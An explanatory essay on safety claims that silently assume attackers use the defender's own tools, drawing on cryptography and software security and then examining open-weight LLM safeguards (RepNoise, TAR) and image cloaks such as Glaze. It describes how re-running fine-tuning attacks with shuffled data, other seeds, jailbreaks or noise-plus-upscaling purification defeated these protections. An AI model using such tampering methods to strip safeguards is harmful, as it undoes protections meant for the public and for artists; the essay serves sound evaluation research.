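# Safety claims that assume the attacker uses the defender's own tools

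## What it means for a claim to depend on the attacker's tools

A claim that an AI system is safe against misuse means that some kind of attacker cannot get it to do certain things. Some of these claims hold only while attackers use software that the defender wrote or chose, such as the defender's training code or chat message format. They don't cover an attacker who uses other software, even if the people who made them didn't notice this limit. Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades.

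On 1 April 2003, the security researcher Steven Bellovin published RFC 3514, *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003). RFCs (Requests for Comments) are the numbered memos in which internet engineers set out their protocols, though this one carries a notice that it specifies no standard of any kind. It addresses a real difficulty that firewalls, the filters at the edge of a network, have in telling malicious packets of data from merely unusual ones. Bellovin proposed using an unused bit in each packet's header, set to 0 for harmless packets and 1 for attack packets. Firewalls must drop all incoming packets marked 1 and let the others through. Operating systems must offer programs a way to set the bit, and attack programs "MUST use it".

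The scheme would work very well if attackers followed this last rule and marked their own packets. Bellovin noted in jest that security mechanisms "depend critically on the evil bit being set properly". Such a rule is a **compliance assumption**, a condition on the attacker's behaviour that a safety claim needs but nothing forces the attacker to meet. An **enforced condition** is one that the defender can impose. RFC 3514 has both. The firewall's owner can enforce the dropping of marked packets, but not the marking, which happens on the attacker's machine. The memo also makes a less obvious compliance assumption, that all attackers are outside the firewall. Bellovin called this "axiomatic", and many network administrators have actually believed it.

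### Threat models

A threat model describes the attacker a defence should withstand: what they want, what they can reach, what they know and what resources they have. In RFC 3514, the attacker is someone outside the network who wants to get in and who follows the memo's rules. Writing out a threat model is useful because it can expose absurd assumptions like this one.

Any assumed limit on the attacker, such as a budget of attack iterations, needs a reason. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of how defences erode when an attacker continues training the model, repeats an older recommendation that testers check that doubling the number of iterations does not raise the attacker's success. The reason it reports is that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 iterations but not 1,000. Testers who stop at 100 have usually run out of patience or money, which does not show that an attacker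 would stop there too.

Work on language models often uses "threat model" more widely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) uses it to cover all the design choices of the defence and the attack, including software settings and the set of test questions. If a paper leaves one of these out, such as how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) the attacker may alter, its results can differ considerably from those of a similar paper. The wide definition is useful for comparing experiments, but it also groups the tester's own choices with facts about the attacker. This is one way that compliance assumptions arise, because a setting chosen to make an experiment run becomes an unintended limit on what attackers are assumed to do.

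### Assuming compliance and forcing it

Cryptography has an exact version of the distinction. In secure multiparty computation, several people who do not trust each other compute something from their private inputs, such as the winner of a sealed auction, without revealing those inputs. A protocol prescribes which messages each party sends. A *semi-honest* adversary controls some of the parties and follows the protocol, but tries to learn what it can from the messages. *How to Play any Mental Game*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, describes semi-honest parties as sending the prescribed messages but keeping and sharing all intermediate results. A *malicious* adversary may send any messages it likes.

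Both definitions of security compare the protocol with an imaginary world in which a perfectly trusted outsider collects the inputs, does the computation and hands back the results. Nobody in that world learns more than their own input and output. A protocol is secure against semi-honest adversaries if a program called a simulator, which gets only the inputs and outputs of the corrupted parties, can produce a record indistinguishable from what those parties see in a real run. If it can, the messages gave nothing away. For malicious adversaries the definition is stronger:

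> For every adversary A there is a simulator S such that Real(A) ≈ Ideal(S).

Real(A) is what happens to all parties, including the honest ones, when A attacks the protocol. Ideal(S) is what happens when S attacks the imaginary world, and ≈ means that no feasible test can tell the two apart. The important words are "for every adversary A". The semi-honest definition covers every choice of corrupted parties, but it assumes they follow the protocol, so it has no "for every" over their behavior.

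Why would anyone settle for the weaker guarantee? Mainly because of cost. Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, called semi-honest security "weak" and suitable only where the participants essentially trust each other, but they also found very few efficient protocols that withstood malicious adversaries. They proposed a middle course for people who will cheat if they expect to get away with it. If a strategy cheats successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties catch the cheat with probability at least ε·*p*, where ε is the "deterrence factor". In their general two-party protocol one side sends ℓ scrambled copies of the computation, the other side opens all but one to check them, and each bit of input travels as *m* random shares. This gives

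> ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)),

so that three copies and three shares yield ⅔ × ¾ = ½, and ten of each about 9/10. The guarantee of detection holds however the adversary behaves. Whether detection deters anyone is another matter, and Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies and institutions that cannot afford the embarrassment. A person running a downloaded model at home has nobody to be embarrassed in front of.

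Goldreich and his co-authors also showed how to turn a protocol that assumes compliance into one that enforces it. Each party first commits to its input, which hides the input from the others and prevents the party from changing it later. To generate a party's randomness, that party commits to a random string *r*, another openly sends a string *r′*, and the first party must use the two combined, so neither can control the result. Each later message comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it is exactly the message the protocol prescribes for the committed input and randomness, without revealing either. If a proof fails, the honest parties stop. A party that deviates from the protocol is therefore caught, though it can still choose its input at the outset or quit partway through. The method also needs an honest party that checks every message and can refuse to continue.

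### Rules enforced in the client

Ordinary software has the same problem when a program on the provider's machine (the server) relies on a program on the user's machine (the client) to protect it. The non-profit MITRE lists this as number 602 in its catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry, *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, describes a server that accepts two commands, one to check a user's password and one to change a user's address. The official client sends the second command only after the first has succeeded, but the server doesn't check this. An attacker can therefore remove the password step from the client and change other people's addresses.

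The remedy is for the server to repeat every check the client makes. MITRE still sees some use in the client's checks. They help honest users correct their mistakes, and if the server receives input that the official client would have blocked, that is a sign of an attack. A compliance assumption can therefore be useful in a system, as long as no security claim depends on it.

Engineers still make this elementary mistake. MITRE cites a 2022 study of industrial control products from ten vendors, several of which left authentication to the client. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, listed 285 vulnerabilities under *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, one of them published on 13 October 2026.

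### What an attacker can replace in a language model

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called **weights**. Training sets the weights, which together with the input text determine the probability of each possible next token. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers, so that users send text in and get text back, or it can publish them. A model with published weights is called *open-weight*, and anyone can download, run and change it.

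**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and it changes the model's weights. Developers use it for **refusal training**, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but anyone with a copy of the weights can use it to undo that training. **Tampering** means changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text), by fine-tuning or otherwise. Because refusal training holds up poorly against tampering, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) argues that open-weight models need **durable safeguards**, which are built into the weights and meant to survive tampering.

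Other parts are in the software around the weights. A **chat template** is the fixed format of markers that separates the user's text from the model's reply. In **sampling**, the software picks the next token from the probabilities the model has computed, using a rule that whoever runs the software can set. A **watermark** is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text, often produced by slightly adjusting the sampling, that a suitable detector can use to tell that a model wrote the text. **Quantisation** stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This changes the weights slightly and involves no harmful training.

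While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer chooses the template, the sampling rule and the precision, so these are enforced conditions. (A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service gives up some control over the weights.) Once the developer publishes the weights, these conditions all become compliance assumptions, even though the weights themselves are unchanged. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) states that control mechanisms cannot constrain the inputs and outputs of a model that malicious users can access directly. MITRE's remedy therefore fails because there is no server on which to repeat the check, and the cryptographers' remedy fails because there is no honest party to refuse to continue.

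An **evaluation harness** is the software, prompts, attacks and scoring rules used to test a model or a defence. Testers commonly use it to measure an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The result depends on *elicitation*, the evaluator's effort to draw out the most a model can do. It also depends on the *attack configuration*, which is one full choice of method, code, data, settings and random seed (the number from which a program derives its "random" choices). The attacks that the testers tried form the *tested set*, and those that the safety claim covers form the *claimed set*. An **adaptive attacker** knows the defence and changes method in response to it, so has no reason to stay within the tested set.

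### Secrecy, stated limits and unstated ones

People often confuse relying on the attacker's compliance with relying on the attacker's ignorance. The classic rule about ignorance comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which lists six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs meant secrecy of the tables, code books and machines, not of the key. He reasoned that so many people held the apparatus that any engagement might expose it. He wanted the War Ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which security depends only on the choice of keys and everything else counts as public knowledge, along with Claude Shannon's shorter version,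 "the enemy knows the system".

RFC 3514 does not depend on secrecy, since Bellovin published the whole design. It fails because an attacker who has read it can choose not to comply. Conversely, a developer with an undisclosed filter on its own servers may depend on secrecy but not on anyone's cooperation. Defenders who publish their code therefore answer the objection that their defence relies on secrecy, but they don't show whether it relies on the attacker's compliance. Publishing the code may even make that reliance harder to notice, because outside testers will be tempted to use the same code in their attacks.

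Limits of scope are a separate matter. No defence works against everything, and a claim can reasonably name its limits, as a safe's burglary rating does with tools and minutes. Kerckhoffs disputed one such limit. Some authorities of his day held that a field cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because orders in war soon lose their value. Kerckhoffs replied that the commander of a besieged town may send news that stays sensitive for much longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read the next one in the same key. I think most readers would agree that he had the better argument, but his opponents had done nothing improper, because they had stated the limit and so allowed him to dispute it.

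A more recent example is the threat model in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025). It assumes attackers have a weaker open-weight model without guardrails and a stronger proprietary model with heavy safety training. The paper bases this on the observations that open-weight models had historically trailed proprietary ones by at least six months and that modest fine-tuning strips open-weight models of their guardrails. Because the paper states these observations, a reader who doubts that the gap still exists can see which part of the argument depends on it.

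When a limit is unstated, somebody has to find it by going through everything the attack used and asking who controls it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that several recent safeguards for open-weight models assume, without saying so, that an attacker must teach the model harmful behaviour by fine-tuning. However, models already hold a good deal of harmful knowledge, and an attacker can try to draw it out by jailbreaking them, which requires no training. When Kuo and colleagues used well-known attacks without fine-tuning, attack success rates on three benchmarks rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The earlier experiments may have been sound tests of resistance to fine-tuning, but it is a mistake to read them as tests of resistance to tampering in general. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* accordingly calls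 robustness to harmful fine-tuning an "incomplete notion of tamper-resistance".

Such gaps can usually be explained without bad faith. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security for nine methodological pitfalls, and concluded that these can occur in careful work, "often without being explicitly recognized". The pitfalls are broader than compliance assumptions, but a compliance assumption can also enter careful work unnoticed, even through code the defenders did not write. The developers of TAR, a durable safeguard, report in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that a standard software library had been replacing the random seeds users chose with a default one. They discovered this only after other researchers reordered the attacker's training data and saw the safeguard's robustness vary.

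## Listing what a claim requires of the attacker

Unstated limits on the attacker are easier to find if the evaluator first rewrites the safety claim in the "for every" form that cryptographers use for malicious adversaries:

> For every attack *a* in the set *A*, harm(*a*) ≤ *t*.

*A* is the set the claim covers. Harm(*a*) is the quantity that is supposed to stay low, such as an attack success rate or the share of forged pictures that pass for an artist's own, and *t* is its highest acceptable value. Many claims leave *A* unstated. "This safeguard resists fine-tuning" could mean that it resists all fine-tuning, or only fine-tuning with the developer's own script, which is a much weaker claim.

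Tests cover only the tested set, *T*. If everything in *T* also belongs to *A*, then

> highest harm over *T* ≤ highest harm over *A*,

so tests can understate the worst attack but, apart from measurement error, cannot overstate it. One attack above *t* refutes the claim, while a thousand below it do not establish it. The average over the tested attacks is almost irrelevant, because an attacker has no reason to use the average attack.

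Cryptographers can often prove the step from *T* to *A*. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that developers adopt many mitigations because they appear to work in practice. An evaluator therefore has to argue for that step, and the argument needs a list of what the attacker could change.

### Who controls each component

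The table lists the components that usually lie between the attacker and the harm, and who chooses each one in three situations. The last column covers a picture that an artist altered, before posting it, to stop others from training an image model on it.

| Component | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded model | Altered picture online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Attacker | Imitator |
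| Training code and settings | Developer | Attacker | Imitator |
| Training data | Developer, or the customer if fine-tuning is for sale | Attacker | Artist at first, then imitator |
| Prompt format | Developer | Attacker | Imitator |
| Sampler | Developer, who may leave some settings to users | Attacker | Imitator |
| Numerical precision | Developer | Attacker | Imitator |
| Interface | Developer | Attacker | Imitator |
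| Detector or filter | Developer | Attacker, who can switch it off | Imitator, who can use one to spot altered pictures |
| Agent software (lets a model use tools) | Developer or customer | Attacker | Rarely relevant |
| Scorer | Evaluator in a test, attacker in real use | The same | The same |

The scorer is easy to overlook. In a test, the evaluator decides what counts as a harmful answer or a good forgery, but a real attacker applies their own standard and can discard the failures.

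For each row, the evaluator then notes which values were tested and which values an attacker could choose. If every test used the defender's own value but an attacker could choose another, the row probably contains a compliance assumption. Changing one row at a time will not find all of these assumptions, because some attacks work only when several rows are changed together.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on predictive models is a useful cross-check. It lists six attacker capabilities: control of training data, the model, test data and source code, query access, and the degree of control over training labels. Source code includes the random number generator and third-party libraries, the kind of component that misled TAR's developers. NIST classifies the attacker's knowledge separately, and an evaluator should do the same, because someone may know everything about a hosted model and still be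 unable to change any of it.

Each condition then goes into one of three groups.

- **Enforced:** the evaluator can name the mechanism by which the defender imposes the condition.
- **Costly to break:** the attacker can break the condition but must spend money, time or skill. This needs a figure and a date, since such costs tend to fall.
- **Merely assumed:** breaking the condition costs the attacker little or nothing.

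People most often make mistakes with the middle group. A condition that nobody has tried to break can look hard to break, but it belongs with the assumptions until somebody has measured how hard it is.

### What image cloaks claim

An image cloak is a small change to a picture, ideally too faint to notice, meant to spoil the result when someone trains or runs an image model on the picture. Cloaks make a good worked example because the defender acts once, before publishing the picture, and the attacker chooses nearly everything else.

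*Glaze* (2023) describes a cloak against style mimicry, in which an imitator fine-tunes a text-to-image model on an artist's work and then generates new pictures in that style. Let *x* be the picture, *δ* the cloak and Φ a feature extractor, the part of an image model that turns a picture into a numerical description. Glaze first makes a copy of *x* in a different style *s*, written Ω(*x*, *s*). It then looks for the cloak that minimises

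> distance( Φ(*x* + *δ*), Φ(Ω(*x*, *s*)) ), with the visible change kept below a budget *p*.

The cloaked picture looks much like the original to a person, but the extractor gives it roughly the same description as a work in the other style. A model fine-tuned on such pictures should learn the wrong style. Mist, another cloak, steers the description towards that of an unrelated image. Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser, the part of the model that builds a picture out of noise, and simulates the imitator's fine-tuning while it computes the cloak.

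Glaze claimed to protect against a broad set of attackers. Its threat model gives the imitator the weights of a good general model, some of the artist's pictures, plenty of computing power, and knowledge of Glaze that they can use to adapt. The tests were also broader than many. On the main measure, more than 93% of surveyed artists rated the protection successful when imitator and artist used the same extractor. The share stayed above 90% with different extractors, and was 87.2% when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of the pictures. It remained above 87% when imitators added noise to the pictures or compressed them, and above 85% when they cleaned up the resulting forgeries. The developers acknowledged that imitators could still train on art from before Glaze existed, and that some future countermeasure might defeat the cloak.

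The artist can enforce very little of this. They can make sure that an imitator gets only the cloaked file, provided no clean copy is already online, but the imitator chooses the training script, the base model and any processing before training. Glaze's tests varied each of these a little, but a claim about adaptive imitators requires tests that vary them as much as an imitator could.

### Changing the imitator's script and preprocessing

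Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that Glaze weakened when they used a popular off-the-shelf fine-tuning script, even before they tried to defeat it. The Glaze team sent them its own script, which differed mainly in the library, model and training settings. That script used version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, although the Glaze paper reports version 2.1. On the same artist's cloaked pictures, Glaze held up under its developers' script and did much worse under the other. The comparison shows that the result depended on the fine-tuning setup, which artists cannot control, but not which of the differences mattered, because several things changed at once.

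The preprocessing assumption was narrower. Glaze's developers had tested compression followed by upscaling, in which a second model enlarges the picture and fills in detail. Hönig and colleagues replaced the compression with random noise, because the upscaler's training had included noisy pictures. Noise alone does not remove a cloak, and they observed that upscaling alone roughly preserves it. Using both removed most of the cloak's effect.

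To measure this, they ran a user study with three cloaks, ten artists (five historical and five contemporary) and ten subjects to depict. They fine-tuned models on 18 pictures per artist and tested each cloak with no countermeasure and with each of four countermeasures. Five crowd workers compared each image from a model trained on cloaked art with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art, choosing which had better quality and, separately, which better matched the artist's style. The study accepted answers only from workers who got at least 80% of the control questions right. A score of 50% means the cloak made no visible difference, and a score near 0% means the cloak worked very well.

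| Cloak | No countermeasure (quality / style) | Noise, then upscaling | Best of four countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% / 21.8% | 45.0% / 44.0% | 56.6% / 52.4% |
| Glaze | 22.2% / 30.8% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 56.6% / 51.2% |
| Mist | 9.0% / 19.4% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |

The first column for Glaze shows the effect of the script. Hönig and colleagues calculated that Glaze's published results implied at most 10% on this scale, because mimicry had failed in 4% of cases with unprotected art and succeeded in 6% with cloaked art. The two studies are not quite comparable, since Glaze's raters were artists who judged whether each forgery succeeded, while Hönig and colleagues used crowd workers who chose between pairs. Most artists they approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools.

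The last column compares the best of four attempts, chosen by the raters' votes, with a single attempt on unprotected art, so a useless cloak would no longer be expected to score 50%. The comparison still reflects real use fairly, because an imitator can also try four methods and keep the one they like.

Averages hide large differences between artists. With noise and upscaling against Glaze, one contemporary artist's scores were 12% for quality and 30% for style, while another's were 54% and 58%. The low scores tended to come from artists whose style the model copied badly even from unprotected work. Artists have no way to check which group they are in.

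### The reply from Glaze

The Glaze team confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the attack often degrades the picture, particularly faces, textured art and high-contrast work, because the upscaler replaces the artist's pixels with estimated ones. The team had first tested its own upscaler, and later acknowledged that the researchers' code gave better images. Hönig and colleagues had checked for such damage by processing uncloaked originals from six artists. Raters preferred the quality of the processed version half the time and its style 48.3% of the time. The objection may still hold for some artists even if it fails on average, because two pictures per artist are too few to rule out damage to particular kinds of art.

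The larger disagreement was about how useful an imperfect tool is. The Glaze team argued that people benefit from virus scanners and spam filters even though these have no guarantee against future attacks. It also argued that artists know protection is a continuing struggle and will cloak their pictures again as new versions appear. The team immediately released version 2.1, which was more resistant to this attack.

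This is a reasonable defence of the smaller claim that Glaze hinders imitators who take no countermeasures, but a weaker defence of the original claim. The best attack used only techniques that existed before the cloaks came out, so the warning about future countermeasures does not cover it. The comparison with virus scanners is also imperfect, because an updated scanner protects the whole computer, while an updated cloak does nothing for a picture that someone has already downloaded. An artist who posts work only because they trust the cloak is also worse off than without it if the cloak fails. In *Glaze*'s own survey, over 95% of artists posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to reduce or remove it because of AI mimicry.

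The update did not end the matter. *GLEAN* (2024) trained a new removal method on the output of version 2.1 and reported promising results.

### Photos that cannot be recalled

The argument about downloaded pictures comes from earlier work on faces. Fawkes and LowKey cloak a person's photos so that a face-recognition system that collects them will fail to recognise that person in later, ordinary photos. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) described the contest as a game in rounds. In each round, people post newly cloaked photos, and the recogniser's owner may train on everything collected so far. If the owner finds a training method that defeats all the cloaks up to some date, they can train on photos from before that date and ignore the rest. Faces change slowly enough that old photos stay useful for years.

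A safety claim for a face cloak therefore has to cover every recogniser that anyone will build while the photos are still useful. Each entry in the component list needs a date, and for a published photo most of those dates are in the future.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two ways the owner could respond. In the first, the owner runs the public cloaking tool on a set of faces and trains the recogniser to treat cloaked and clean photos of a person alike. The cloaks had raised an ordinary recogniser's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%, but after this retraining, people who used cloaks were no harder to identify than anyone else. In the second, the owner knows nothing about cloaks and switches to a different recogniser. Version 1.0 of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the model it targeted but failed against MagFace and against a recogniser built on CLIP, a general image model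 from OpenAI. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against the CLIP recogniser.

They present the second result as a benefit of waiting, but MagFace appeared in March 2021, a month before that version of Fawkes, so the attacker needed only a model the cloak had not targeted. A separate experiment on ordinary object recognition gives better evidence about the effect of time. Perturbations made against the leading models of 2015 worked well on models of that period and hardly at all on later ones.

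Cloaking again with a better tool did not help much either. When half of a person's photos had the old Fawkes cloak and half the new one, the error rate of the model the new version targeted fell from 100% to 6%. A single uncloaked photo also greatly reduced the protection. The experiments used curated, aligned celebrity photos, which probably made recognition easier than in practice. That affects the percentages more than it affects the recogniser's owner's ability to respond after the photos are cloaked, which the owner can always do.

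### Cloaks since 2025

Newer attacks also drop the assumption that an imitator will not use the cloaking tool. Glaze and Nightshade, a related tool that aims to corrupt models trained on its pictures, have together had almost nine million downloads, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). Anyone who can download a cloaking tool can make as many matched pairs of clean and cloaked pictures as they like. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such examples to recognise a cloak's pattern and remove it. Their detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms. Glaze's developers had tested a general-purpose outlier detector, which found fewer than 53% of Glaze's pictures, but it had learned only from the artist's originals. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations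 in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes LightShed's success to the regular structure of existing cloaks, which makes their patterns easy to learn.

Other work shows that a cloak's protection can depend heavily on purification, meaning any processing that strips out a cloak before training or editing. *Fragile by Design* (2025) tested two cloaks against models personalised to one individual's face. Both worked well without purification and failed completely after a standard purifier was applied at its default strength. Yet the tests behind new cloaks can still be narrow. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) concludes that its cloak is robust to common purification techniques, listing noise, blur, compression, resizing and super-resolution (another name for upscaling). It lists noise and super-resolution separately,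 although Hönig and colleagues had shown a year earlier that combining the two is what defeats cloaks.

By 2026 purification took little skill. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to general-purpose image models with a short written instruction and did not adapt the attack to the protection. This defeated six schemes in eight case studies, including Mist, some watermarks and a cloak against face manipulation. The general model did better than a specialised attack in all four studies that compared the two. The paper reports the best result from eight instructions for each study, so a single try would do somewhat worse, but an imitator can also try eight. More capable models removed more of the protection.

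Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, separated two conditions that people often change together. They tested six cloaks that are meant to spoil AI editing of a picture, on 2,100 editing tasks. The measure was how closely an edit of the protected picture matched the same edit of the clean one, in decibels, where higher means that the cloak has done less. For a cloak called AdvPaint the results were:

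| Condition changed | Similarity to the clean edit |
|---|---|
| None: the editing model that the cloak targeted | 13.83 dB |
| A later version of the editing model | 13.87 dB |
| Ordinary JPEG compression first | 16.94 dB |
| A purifier with a different architecture first | 19.35 dB |
| The same purifier on a picture with no cloak | 19.58 dB |

Changing only the version of the editor made almost no difference to the cloak, and four of the other five cloaks did slightly better against the later version. A developer who tested just that change could honestly report that the cloak carries over to other models. The purifier removed nearly all of the cloak's effect. It took about four hours to train and one minute per picture on a single graphics card, and it needed no knowledge of the cloak. A claim that a condition is hard to break should include figures like these. Zhao and colleagues also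 point out that someone may break the condition without meaning harm, since ordinary editing software can strip out a cloak by accident.

Developers have responded by including purification in their threat models. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) designs its cloak to counter the purifier and reports some resistance in representative settings. The defense no longer assumes that attackers won't purify, but it still assumes which purifier they will use. Pleimling and colleagues tried something similar by building their own image model into the design of two protections, and the model still removed both.

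*VOID* (2026) makes one of the strongest recent claims for a cloak. It reports that its protection survives noise, smoothing, compression, two purification methods designed for cloaks, and imitators who adapt their training. In its tests, adapting the training took substantial resources and still did not produce usable forgeries. The paper also notes that earlier adaptive tests mostly retrained a single part of the image model, so its own tests cover more than most on that row of the table. However, the developers ran these tests themselves, as Glaze's did, and could not include the image models that people will later use on the same pictures.

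## Re-running fine-tuning defences with other training code

Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded language model chooses the training script, just as an imitator training on a cloaked picture does. Developers of a durable safeguard must test it against fine-tuning, and they usually write the attacks themselves. Outside researchers reran the developers' own attacks on two 2024 defences, RepNoise and TAR, with small changes, and their results show how much can depend on the attack code.

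### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful capabilities in place and only routes around them, so that a little fine-tuning brings them back. RepNoise is meant to remove the underlying information before release. When a model reads a harmful text, each of its layers computes activations from which later layers predict the next token. RepNoise trains the model until those activations resemble random noise. It does this by minimising a loss, the number that training pushes down, with three parts:

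> loss = ℓ_harmless + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_harmful

Here ℓ_harmless is the model's prediction error on harmless text, so keeping it low preserves ordinary abilities. ℓ_harmful is the error on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes the model worse at producing them. ℓ_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from pure noise, while α and β set how much each part counts. The noise term matters most, because without it the model mainly learned to suppress harmful words in its last layers, which stronger attacks undid. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey from May 2026, likewise describes RepNoise as a shift from keeping outputs safe to removing usable harmful information inside the model.

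Rosati and colleagues aimed to maximise the *minimum* number of training steps that a successful attack needs. Their main test used six attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta, combining three learning rates with two amounts of harmful training data. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.) A classifier scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, but left the model defended with RepNoise between 0.08 and 0.13.

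The paper also says that higher learning rates, more data, a thorough search of the settings or a different set of harmful questions could still defeat RepNoise. It does not mention the order of the training data or the code that runs the training.

### TAR

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated attacks. It is mainly used to keep models from producing hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. Its developers measured success with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge closely related to the hazardous kind. Random guessing would score about 25% on this test.

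Training has two stages. The first pushes the activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RepNoise does. On its own this brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions down to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average. The second stage repeats a cycle: run a short fine-tuning attack on the model, measure how well the safeguard has survived, then adjust the weights from before the attack so that it survives better next time. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* writes the objective as

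> minimise over θ: λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ), with each attack drawn from A_train.

θ stands for the weights before an attack and attack(θ) for the weights after it. A_train is a fixed set of simulated adversaries, and E is the average over attacks drawn from that set. L_TR is high when the safeguard has failed, L_retain is high when the model has lost ordinary abilities, and the two λs are weights. For hazardous knowledge, L_TR is lowest when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, so that it is still only guessing. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the outcome of a whole attack costs too much, so TAR takes the correction that would help the attacked model and applies it to the original.

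The E in this formula is a weakness because TAR minimises the *average* failure over A_train, while a claim of tamper resistance concerns the *worst* attack. For biosecurity, A_train contained six attacks, which all ran for 64 steps with the same optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and the same learning-rate schedule. They differed only in their data and in which of two learning rates they used.

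The developers tested how much the choice of attacks in A_train matters. One two-stage type of attack raised accuracy to 58.7% when they left it out of the set, compared with 29.7% when they included it. They fairly present this as evidence that they can patch weaknesses one by one, but it also shows that protection was much weaker against an attack missing from the set. Protection did carry over to attacks much longer than the 64-step ones, and it lasted longer when the simulated attacks were longer.

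The first version of the paper, from August 2024, reported tests against 28 attacks, most running for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. After the attacks, accuracy on the biosecurity questions averaged 31.3%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and between 57% and 60% for four other defences. Twenty of the 28 attacks applied the same basic method to the same dataset with different settings. The two that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, broke the safeguard. The developers reported this openly, but it is hard to see in an average. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 28% and two raise it to 65%, the average is still below 31%.

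### Shuffling the data

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google re-tested both defences. They picked these two because the developers had defined their threat models clearly, and they used only fine-tuning, the one kind of attack that either defence addresses. (Researchers have since attacked TAR in other ways too.)

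Qi and colleagues attacked the released RepNoise model using its developers' attack code, settings, data and scoring, but shuffled the training data. The original code did not shuffle the data and always took the model's most likely next token when generating answers to test questions, so the experiment had no randomness and rerunning it would have produced the same score. Qi and colleagues ran each shuffled attack five times. The published scores fell within the range they found, so the original report was accurate. At the two higher learning rates, however, the most successful of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

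TAR gave a similar result. Its developers had reported that two of the attacks left accuracy on the biosecurity questions near 25% and a third raised it to about 45%. In the re-runs, which used five seeds per attack, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, not far below the undefended model's 71%.

Reporting the highest of five accuracy figures is fair, since an attacker can make the same selection. The biosecurity part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, so the standard error of a single figure is at most 1.4 percentage points. Selecting the highest of five could add a point or two by chance, but not 35.

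TAR's developers later found that the random-seed fault in their software library was part of the explanation. Because of the fault, their tests used only data orders that had also been used in TAR's own training. The simulated attacks therefore unintentionally presented the data in sequences the model had already learned to resist.

Zhang's (2025) MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also found that TAR's resistance depended on chance, since the same attack succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others. Zhang still found TAR more resistant than a model with no safeguard, but judged the inconsistency a critical risk because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

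### Why a single run misleads

Suppose an attack works in 30% of runs, depending on the order of the data. A tester who runs it once will see it fail 70% of the time. An attacker who runs it five times succeeds at least once with probability

> 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 1 − 0.168 ≈ 83%.

The attacker can tell which run worked by putting a few questions to each model, and the failures cost only computing time.

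The calculation also works in the other direction, from a tester's failures to the success rates that remain possible. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the tester cannot exclude at 95% confidence:

> p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate not excluded | Attacker's chance in five tries at that rate |
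|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

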